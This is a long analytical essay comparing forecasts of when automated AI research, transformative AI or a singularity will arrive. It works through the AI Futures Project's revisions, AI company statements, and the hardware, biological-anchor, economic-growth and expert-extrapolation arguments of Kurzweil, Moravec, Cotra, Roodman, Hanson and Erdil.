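Under the new model of December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder became late 2029 and Lifland's became 2032. Newspapers reported a large shift to later dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the old mode, the single most likely year, with the new medians. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the median falls well after the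 mode, so the comparison exaggerated the change.

The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier. Because of new METR measurements, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the task horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that cut alone moves the date about six months earlier.

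The project's latest update, in August 2026, moved the dates slightly earlier again. According to a reader who copied Kokotajlo's medians from the AI Futures Project site, his median for top-expert-dominating AI was November 2028. The reader noticed that the median for a superhuman AI researcher was a month later, although the model treats that as the easier milestone. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. He had lowered these from the model's 70 and nearly 90 per cent, which he thought were overconfident.

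Kokotajlo and Lifland have shared data and a model for more than a year, yet their forecasts still differ by about two years. When a reader asked why they had not converged, Lifland said in the discussion of the August update that this was "somewhat concerning". They disagree about model settings that the data do not determine, and readers can hardly expect to do better by choosing between them.

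Anyone planning around these dates has reason to allow for deliberate delay and for AGI arriving long after the median date. Until August, the authors had not settled whether their forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical slowdowns. Since then they have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so their medians, like any date given "absent defeaters", leave out the chance of a pause. In December 2025 Lifland's 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085. Kokotajlo, who was more confident, gave a 6 per cent chance of no AGI by 2050.

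An early automated coder doesn't guarantee an early singularity either. Lifland gives an even chance of an automated coder by mid-2030 and a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence follows within three years. If the two are independent, they imply at least a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence by mid-2033. That figure is a minimum because it leaves out a later coder followed by a faster takeoff, and an earlier coder followed by a slower one. On his estimates, superintelligence before the mid-2030s is a serious possibility, but someone could accept them and still think a later date more likely.

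### What people at the AI companies expect

Some people at the leading companies expect AI research to become fully automated at least as soon as Kokotajlo does. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. His median is therefore in 2028. This milestone is much more demanding than an automated coder, because a system that designs its successor alone also needs research taste.

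OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. By its own measurements, it had already built an "automated research intern" that carries out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The date is a target rather than a forecast, and companies often miss their targets, but it shows what OpenAI is organising its work around. In the same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress and support international cooperation.

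These companies sell the systems whose future they describe, and investors will pay more for a firm that seems about to automate research. Anthropic's coding tool was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, so expectations about automated coding directly affect its business. The companies' staff are also self-selected, much as singularitarians are.

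Kokotajlo and colleagues put little weight on company predictions, but they don't ignore them. If nobody at these companies thought an automated coder possible by 2029, that would be good evidence against one, so it must count a little in favour that some informed people do expect one. They add that researchers they respect make the same predictions in private, where there is less to gain from hype. Amodei's essay offers the companies' defenders another argument, because a firm that only wanted to attract customers would have little reason to ask for a slower pace. This argument is fairly weak, since a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect the leading firms. Kokotajlo's own example is more persuasive because he broke publicly with OpenAI in 2024 and has no model to sell, yet gives dates close to Clark's.

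Financial interest also doesn't show which predictions are wrong. Judging that requires checking each one, and the boldest, Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027, looks weak. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to clearly falsify it by mid-2027. But the piece also expected AI to make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027, and in August 2026 Kokotajlo already estimated a twofold speedup for coding. So Anthropic's prediction can fail even if progress keeps up with a forecast that most people would call fast.

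### The claim that the singularity has begun

Altman made the earliest claim of all in June 2025, more than a year before his remark of July 2026. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* announced that "the takeoff has started". He described humanity as close to building digital superintelligence, so he was not claiming that it already existed. He said scientists were already more productive with AI, and he called using AI to speed up AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code without help.

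Altman uses "singularity" to mean something close to Kurzweil's accelerating change, but with no threshold. In his picture, progress follows one smooth exponential curve that looks steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it, and people soon take each new wonder for granted. On such a curve, 2025 is no more the beginning than 1995 is. Unlike Vinge, Altman does not mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and he went on to predict systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027.

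Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity". He was replying to a software entrepreneur who had completed more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. If that was his evidence, it was a large increase in one experienced programmer's coding productivity. In the AI Futures model, such an increase comes before even the automated coder.

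For Good and Yudkowsky, the explosion begins when machines can improve machines without waiting for people. By OpenAI's own account, its work doesn't meet that standard. In September 2026, two months after Altman said we are in the singularity, the company wrote that "people still set our research priorities", and its target date for an automated researcher was eighteen months away.

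## The case for the 2040s from long-run trends

People who expect the singularity in the 2040s mostly rely on much longer trends than METR's task horizon. They take a quantity with decades or even millennia of history, such as the price of computing or the size of the world economy, decide what level would amount to a singularity, and work out when the trend will reach it. Their forecasts don't depend on which AI system is best this year or how much faster it makes programmers, but they do assume that the trend will continue and that the chosen level means something. Critics attack both assumptions.

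### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how much computing $1,000 bought, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years before 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law covers only the last part of that record, the integrated circuit. The earlier machines used electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each of these technologies followed an S-shaped curve, and a new one took over when it levelled off. Kurzweil therefore expected another technology to keep computing improving after Moore's law ended, which he thought would happen by 2019, but he had only four such transitions as evidence.

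He called the general pattern the law of accelerating returns. Better tools are one cause of it, and the other is that a technology that pays attracts more money for its own improvement. In his model, computing power per dollar is proportional to W, what people know about building computers. New knowledge arrives in proportion to all the computing that people buy, which is power per dollar times spending. If spending grows exponentially at a rate n, then

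W′(t) = k · e^(nt) · W(t)

and the growth rate, k · e^(nt), itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. It outruns any ordinary exponential, but W stays finite in every year, so he still has to choose a threshold.

Kurzweil bases his threshold on the computing power of the human brain. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. The date of 2045 comes from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which used a slightly lower figure for the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows.

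1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together also manage about 10²⁶.
4. By the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ on its own, so each year's new machines will add a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

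Kurzweil thought the expansion of intelligence would be profound enough to count as the singularity when it reached a billionfold, which he did not expect by the early 2030s.

AI Impacts objected that nothing in particular happens when new machines reach a billion times the capacity of all human brains. If machines that together match all human brains arrive each year from the early 2030s, it is hard to see why the disruption should wait another decade or more. The billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound, since something drastic should have happened by then. If capacity grows at a steady exponential rate between Kurzweil's two points, new machines would have a thousand times the capacity of all human brains around 2036 and a million times around 2041, and he gives no reason to prefer 2045 to either date.

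The calculation also assumes that computing prices fall very quickly. Between steps 1 and 4, the computing that $1,000 buys grows a billionfold, which takes 30 doublings. If "the early 2030s" means 2032, Kurzweil allowed 13 years for them, or about five months each. At one doubling a year, the pace he reported in 2001, the same growth would take until 2062. He argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move his dates by relatively few years, but that holds only while growth is as fast as he assumed.

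Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI rests on the same hardware trend and on a claim about software. He accepted that hardware alone wasn't enough, but expected researchers to learn the rest by scanning the brain and copying how it works, since the resolution of scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. The neuroscientist David Linden replied that Kurzweil was confusing the collection of data with insight, which grows far more slowly. AI Impacts added that Kurzweil showed only that software would improve quickly in some sense, without estimating how many years it would take. Companies built the systems that now come closest to human-level work by training them on huge collections of text, rather than from brain scans. If 2029 turns out to be about right, Kurzweil will have been right about the hardware, even though he expected the software to come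 from studying the brain.

His prediction for 2029 also varies. In 2005 he expected a machine that could pass the Turing test by conversing so well that a judge could not distinguish it from a person. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which is a far higher standard.

Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates. He expects people to have merged with their machines by 2045, so his singularity is more an expansion of human minds than the arrival of a rival to them. He used to say that people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045, but in an interview about the new book he said a millionfold. On the 2005 curve, lowering the threshold by a factor of a thousand should have made the date about four years earlier. He kept 2045, which supports AI Impacts'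 complaint that the threshold had little effect on the date.

### Earlier dates from the same hardware trend

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who had been extrapolating computer prices since the 1970s, estimated the brain's power differently. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion about a million times over, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. As a check, he noted that the chess computer Deep Blue had a thirtieth of that power when it beat Garry Kasparov, and he thought it plausible that a human brain would be only about one-thirtieth efficient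 at something as unnatural as chess.

This estimate is 200 times lower than Kurzweil's of 2001. At one doubling a year, that difference is worth less than eight years.

Moravec's dates moved much further than that over his career. He described the changes himself in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

| When he made the estimate | Brain's power (operations per second) | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
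|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories receive | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's date moved back mostly because he lowered his assumption about how much anyone would pay for the machine. His higher estimate of the brain's computing power explains only a small part of the delay. In 1974 he found that the cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in the brain estimate adds ten years, and the more than millionfold drop in the machine's price, from billions of dollars to $1,000, adds over thirty. Together they account for nearly the whole shift from 1984 to about 2030.

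By 1998 Moravec thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". His trend for computing prices held up well for a long time. Grace (2015) found that computing cost about $3 per billion operations per second, against about $1 on Moravec's 1997 curve. But he was wrong about the economics. AI companies were willing to pay supercomputer prices because they could train one model and sell its use to millions of people.

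Vinge also based his window of 2005 to 2030 largely on hardware. His 1993 paper described a workshop held the year before, where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. That gives 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's own window. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave those computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every 18 months, the first gap takes 15 years to close and the second takes 50, which puts parity at 2007 and 2042 respectively.

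Vinge expected the software to be difficult, with many false starts, and concluded that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. That fits poorly with his window, since the later part of the workshop's range leaves no time for a delay. He also acknowledged that if the brain was as powerful as the second minority thought, chip design might become too complex for engineers to manage before hardware matched the brain. Hardware progress would then level off, and there might never be a singularity.

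All these forecasts depend on a guess about how long software will lag behind hardware, and that guess moves the date by decades. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes several examples. In 1988 David Waltz expected hardware to match the brain in 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years. In 2015 Richard Sutton gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040, partly because he thought the software had an even chance of following within a decade of sufficient hardware. In 1996 Yudkowsky combined the hardware trend with a simple model of computers improving computers and put the singularity in 2021.

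### Biological anchors

The most detailed forecast of this kind is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation commissioned it to find out when human-level AI would arrive. Moravec and Kurzweil had compared the brain with the computer that runs an AI, but Cotra focused mainly on the far larger amount of computation needed to train one. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together count as transformative AI.

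Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) explains Cotra's method in two steps. She first estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train a transformative model with the techniques of 2020. She had no such model to measure, so she used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Median FLOP for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
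| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

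The "horizon" is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A second or so of reading is enough for predicting the next word, but running a company might require years. Cotra's short horizon goes up to about 17 minutes of human experience, the medium horizon up to 12 days and the long horizon up to 32 years. Because each lesson takes more experience at a longer horizon, training the same network takes about 100,000 times more computation at the long horizon than at the short one. Cotra regarded the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty.

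In the second step she estimated when someone could pay for it. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions were much more cautious than Kurzweil's. At her rate of price decline, the billionfold growth he expected between the early 2030s and the singularity would take until about 2107.

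The model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and 78 per cent by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model overstated the chance of a very early date, because regulation or some other bottleneck could delay it. She also thought it understated the chance of arrival in later decades, because researchers would by then have found approaches other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

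In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI ten years earlier, to 2040. She gave a 15 per cent chance of its arrival by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. She had lowered her standard for what counts as transformative, thought training over short horizons might be enough, and had seen AI advance faster than she expected. Her forecast still left a 40 per cent chance of a date after 2050, which people who quote only the median tend to miss.

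Some readers gave reasons why even the new dates might be too early. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one pointed out that the median transformative model in her report needed 22 trillion pieces of training data, while one estimate put all available public text at only 3.2 trillion words and word fragments. If data runs out, cheaper computation doesn't help much. Another noted that her report, like other forecasts made "absent defeaters", left out events that might halt AI research, and argued that if regulation caused a twenty-year delay, all such dates would look bad in hindsight.

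### Yudkowsky's objection and the corrected forecast

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes two main reasons. Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors, and he expected someone to discover a new way of building AI that nobody could model as a steady gain in efficiency. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and many people could by 1920, but a falling price of flight would not have helped predict that change. Yudkowsky also thought 2050 was too late, because either current methods would succeed sooner or they would be so slow that researchers would find better ones first.

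Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defended the report in more modest terms in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting limits. Training one enormous model is a brute-force way to get transformative AI. Transformative AI will probably arrive no later than the year developers can afford to do this, since they may find a cheaper way first. Used like this, the report supports mid-century as a likely upper limit much better than it supports mid-century as the expected date.

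By 2026 there was enough evidence to see where the forecast had gone wrong. The strange anchors had done little harm because, as Alexander notes, the highest and lowest cancel out, and keeping only the central one hardly changes the result. The serious error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, the part of the model on which Cotra said she had spent the least time. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation required to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for her forecast because researchers had been able to work directly on that narrow task. But progress is slow on easy tasks, where people have already found the simple improvements, and much faster at the frontier. The computation required there was falling by two-thirds every year, whereas she had assumed it would fall by about a quarter.

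Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computation, which counts both hardware and algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor was 300 billion times larger. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach the anchor in 21 years, while growth of 10.7-fold would reach it in 11, in 2031. The full model responds similarly. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added AI systems speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. John Crox reran it in 2025 with measured growth rates and got 2030.

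Alexander concluded that Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. The new paradigm Yudkowsky expected still hadn't appeared, but existing methods had improved faster than Cotra assumed. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to identifying the mistake. He complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two guessed numbers, and he mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly.

After the correction, the case for the 2040s is weaker than it was in 2022. Someone who accepts Cotra's method and the measured growth rates should expect transformative AI around 2030, much as the AI Futures Project does. To get a date in the 2040s from the same model, they have to assume that growth will slow sharply in the next few years. That may well happen, since no company can multiply its spending forever, but the date then depends on a judgement about when the trend will end.

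### Growth curves that reach infinity

A different method uses the growth of the whole economy and needs no estimate of the brain. Suppose that y is world output and that its growth rate rises as output rises, so that dy/dt = a · y^(1+b) with b above zero. Separating the variables and integrating from today's output, y₀, gives

y₀^(−b) − y(t)^(−b) = a · b · t

y(t) = [y₀^(−b) − a · b · t]^(−1/b)

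The bracket reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, at t = 1/(a · b · y₀^b). Since a · y₀^b is today's growth rate, g, the wait is 1/(b · g). Sandberg used the same growth equation for knowledge, with φ equal to 1 + b. The growth rate here rises with output, so each increase brings the next one sooner, whereas in Kurzweil's double exponential it rises as a function of time.

History might plausibly have followed such a curve because, for thousands of years, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas about how to produce things. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. Human-level AI could restore it, because a richer economy could build more machine researchers. Singularitarians therefore see the old curve as evidence of what happens when output can produce more inventors.

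AI Impacts lists an early forecast of this type by Dani Eder, who in 1993 extrapolated both improvements in computer hardware and the accelerating growth of the human population and got 2035 from each. Heinz von Foerster had made a similar population forecast in 1960 and got a date in 2026.

The best-known modern estimate comes from David Roodman's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. He added random shocks to the equation, fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and got a median year of 2047 for output becoming infinite. People in the community still cite the date, and a commenter on Cotra's 2022 update wrote of a trajectory "leading to singularity around 2047" as though it were an observed fact. Roodman, more cautiously, took the infinity as a sign that long-run growth is unstable. The fit cannot show what would replace the curve, and he allowed that the instability could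 end in collapse or in explosive growth.

Recent growth is also too slow to fit the curve. In this equation, the growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the product of b and the years remaining. With an illustrative b of 0.5, an infinity in 2047 would require the world economy to grow by about 9.5 per cent in 2026, but it is growing by roughly 3 per cent. With the same b, growth of 3 per cent puts the infinity 67 years away, in 2093. A supporter of 2047 has to assume that the last few decades were a lull that AI will soon end, and the economic record before AI cannot show that it will.

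## The case for a date late in the century or beyond

Slow growth in the world economy counts against Roodman's date of 2047, and some people think this kind of slowness is the best evidence available. They accept that a singularity is possible but expect it around 2100 or much later. The best known of them is Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993.

### Twenty years of progress in each subfield

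In 2012 Hanson went back to a conference on his old specialty, the use of probability in AI. He then guessed, in *AI Progress Estimate*, that the field had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the same question to experts in other subfields. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight it is easy to define a subfield by whatever has gone well.

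If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years and keeps up the same pace, the years remaining are

20/f − 20

so 10 per cent leaves 180 years and 5 per cent leaves 380. Some of the answers he collected imply these dates:

| Expert and year of answer | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Human level at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 2093 |
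| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 2192 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 2196 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 2396 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | After 3990 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away, and maybe many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated from all his answers and got a median date of 2392.

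The same calculation gives a very different date when less experienced researchers supply the fractions. In the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median was 2056. Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Only eight of the survey's respondents had that much experience, and their median was 2162, while those with less than ten years' experience had a median of 2044. The veterans may have better judgement, but their average also includes slow early years. Those years matter less if the pace has since picked up, and 67 per cent of the survey's respondents said it had.

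Even mild acceleration can bring the date forward by centuries. A subfield that covered 5 per cent of the distance to human level between 1992 and 2012 would get there in 2392 at a constant pace. It would get there in 2080 if its pace doubled every twenty years, and in 2051 if it doubled every ten. The experts Hanson asked in 2012 hadn't noticed any acceleration. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists four who had, all of whom answered in 2014 or later, and two who saw a slowdown.

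The estimates for language now look much too slow. Within ten years of Cardie's answer, companies were selling language models that could translate, summarise and answer questions on most subjects, which is hard to reconcile with a field one-fifth of the way to human level and advancing by one percentage point a year. Kautz had noticed faster progress in the previous five years, so he might not have accepted the date of 2196. Hanson's method treats subfields as separate problems, and it fails when one technique, such as training a large network on a lot of data, advances many of them at once. It may work better for robotic grasping, where Aaron Dollar estimated progress of less than 1 per cent of the way to human level in twenty years.

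In 2019 Hanson still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He also thought progress was unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning. In 2025 Ege Erdil, a forecaster formerly at Epoch AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Hanson likes to extrapolate the share of the economy that AI has automated, which also gives an estimate of centuries. A fluent chatbot doesn't raise that share until it takes over somebody's work. But the share could stay near zero until AI systems were good enough to replace people, then rise quickly, so a low share today is weak evidence of a long wait.

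### Growth modes and brain emulation

Hanson's three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry) allow a much wider range of dates. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) found that output doubled about nine times during the hunting mode and between seven and eight times during the farming mode before a faster mode took over. Before the hunting mode, the largest animal brains had doubled in size about 16 times. He then calculated when the industrial mode would end if it lasted for as many doublings as one of its predecessors.

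| How he modelled growth | Next mode, if industry lasts like a past economic mode | Next mode, if it lasts like brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Four exponentials added together | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| Three modes that can help or replace each other | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| The same three modes, counting only a mode's own doublings while it dominates | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed. Hanson also tested the models by fitting them to data from before 1900. The three-mode version, which he preferred, then dated the full arrival of the industrial mode to about 2060, compared with 2020 when fitted to all the data. He therefore trusted his dates less than his growth rates. In a revised abstract, he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

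Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he counted ten doublings of the industrial economy. The next mode of growth was overdue if industry lasted as many doublings as hunting or farming had, but six doublings remained if it lasted as many as brain growth had, and on that basis he put the switch at around 2075. At the 15-year doubling time he gave, six doublings would last until 2098, so he was presumably allowing for faster growth, as his model does. At 3 per cent annual growth, output doubles every 23 years, and six doublings from 2008 would last until about 2150.

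That happens to match Hanson's estimate from saving. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argues that the economy normally grows slowly because people value the present over the future and demand a decent return before they invest. In a fast growth mode, only the world's wealth would limit investment.

The growth modes alone give no strong reason to expect a late date. Hanson expected a long wait because of the technology he thought would start the next mode. Wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so only something that replaced or greatly improved human labour could speed up the whole economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly make manufacturing equipment cheaper. He thought the best chance of human-level machines within a century was whole brain emulation, which requires fast computers, detailed brain scans and a working model of each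 type of neuron part. He expected the computers and scans in a few decades but thought the models might take much longer. *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), a blog post about an interview with Hanson, agreed that emulation was the most plausible route but said it might take more than fifty years.

Companies have since built very capable AI without copying a brain, which removes much of Hanson's reason to expect a delay but doesn't undermine his account of growth. He had written that rapid growth required only machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as people. Someone who expects such machines in the early 2030s can cite the 2032 date in his table. Ordinary economic growth in 2026 doesn't rule that date out, because he calculated that if the next switch to faster growth were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within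 three years of the first noticeable change.

### Late dates on LessWrong around 2011

LessWrong members who gave late dates mostly argued from the state of technology. In 2013 one researcher close to the Singularity Institute averaged his recent estimates for human-level AI and got 2083, assuming no catastrophe intervened. His main reason was slow progress in software. AI research had been going for about sixty years while computing became steadily cheaper, so its modest results already included the benefit of better hardware. In games, speech, vision and navigation, big innovations didn't seem to be coming much faster than before. If those trends continued, even many tasks that fall far short of general intelligence would take decades more work.

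Hardware was also a concern. Serial speed, the rate at which a processor carries out successive steps, had stopped rising. Chipmakers expected features to reach the size of atoms within ten or twenty years, ending the shrinking that had driven Moore's law.

People who hoped to copy the brain instead were held back by slow progress in neuroscience. The resolution of brain imaging was no longer improving as fast as Kurzweil's forecast required, and a simulation by Sandberg gave a wide spread of likely dates for brain emulation around 2075. According to AI Impacts, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen criticized Kurzweil's date of 2045 in 2011, mostly over the rates of progress in brain science and AI. Genetic enhancement might produce cleverer researchers, but not soon. If scientists took ten to twenty years to develop it and parents took another ten to adopt it widely, the children would reach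 their most productive years between about 2053 and 2063.

Other reasons for expecting a late date were social. Populations in rich countries and China were ageing or heading for decline, which would leave fewer young researchers. War, engineered disease or economic collapse might interrupt the work altogether.

A colleague thought 2083 enormously optimistic because he believed AI's arrival would probably be a disaster. He said that if he believed the date, he would feel great relief and buy more cryonics cover. He thought that for AI to arrive as late as 2120 without a catastrophe, several things would have to happen together: Moore's law would end within two decades, academic AI would stagnate, machine learning would never become general, biotechnology would remain stuck behind regulation, and the world economy would slow. The first researcher replied that the end of Moore's law was already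 on the industry's schedule, and that slower compound growth could delay AI for decades even if nothing stopped.

Others avoided guessing about particular technologies. AI Impacts lists a 2013 analysis by Fallenstein and Mennen, who used a Pareto distribution for the time until a clear sign that human-level AI is near. If a search has already lasted s years without success, the chance that it lasts beyond t years in total is

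P(T > t) = (s/t)^α

where α determines how quickly the chance falls. With α at 1, the median is t = 2s, so sixty years of failure imply another sixty, or about 2073. This ignores everything researchers have learned except that they haven't yet succeeded. Applied again in 2026, the formula gives 2099, because each further year of waiting moves the median two years later. In 2021 Tom Davidson combined the age of the field with a few other general facts, such as how long comparable problems had taken, and got a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2100.

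The late forecasters were right about several facts that turned out to matter less than they expected. Growth in serial speed didn't recover, but developers train neural networks by spreading the arithmetic over thousands of chips in parallel. Progress in neuroscience remained slow, but AI companies hardly needed it. The argument from software has weakened most, because one general method has improved AI's performance in language, coding and mathematics together. Social disruption is still a serious reason to expect delay, and a deliberate slowdown is more realistic now than it was in 2011.

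### The multi-decade case of Erdil and his colleagues

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argued for a long wait while taking recent progress into account. He gave a median of about twenty years until AI could do all remote work, with a 30 per cent chance within ten. That is late by the standards of his field, though most people would consider it early, and he noted that the economist William Nordhaus still thought AI might need more than a century. He and Tamay Besiroglu had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they had no commercial reason to play AI down.

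Automating remote work would not in itself be a singularity. In a discussion recorded in March 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch, also estimated when economic growth would exceed 5 per cent a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil said in about 35 years, or around 2060, and Barnett said in 10 to 15 years. Even Barnett was only 70 to 80 per cent sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would push growth above 30 per cent a year. His median date for such growth would therefore be later than his median date for the AI. At 75 per cent, it would be no earlier than the date by which the AI was about 67 per cent likely to have arrived.

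Erdil and Besiroglu think AI still lacks several major abilities. Besiroglu told Patel that in about ten years AI had mastered complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning and coding. That is roughly one major ability every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. He thought AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, and fully combine sight, sound and text. If only those three are missing, AI would have them by 2034 at a rate of one every three years. The computing trend implies a much later date, because three abilities would take a billionfold increase, and he thought developers could manage only a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before data centres and power stations took up a sizeable share of world output. That is enough for one more ability, and further progress would require a larger economy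 or better methods.

Patel objected that reasoning had looked as hard as long-term planning until developers achieved it by adding perhaps 1 per cent to the computing already used for a model, and that long-term planning might need as little. Besiroglu replied that so small an addition seems sufficient only because developers had already spent years building large models, collecting data and making the models efficient. Building a reasoning model in 2015, he argued, would have been almost impossible.

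Erdil also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. Evolution has had a long time to perfect human movement and everyday planning, but very little to perfect chess. Taking a chess program from average club player to world champion level required a 100,000-fold gain in computing and software efficiency. Human brains differ far less than that in power, so the huge range in human skill suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. People vary much less in their ability to handle objects or run errands, which suggests that these abilities are closer to their limit and harder for machines to match. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get through a cave in the game Pokémon Red, but got stuck there for two days when it played.

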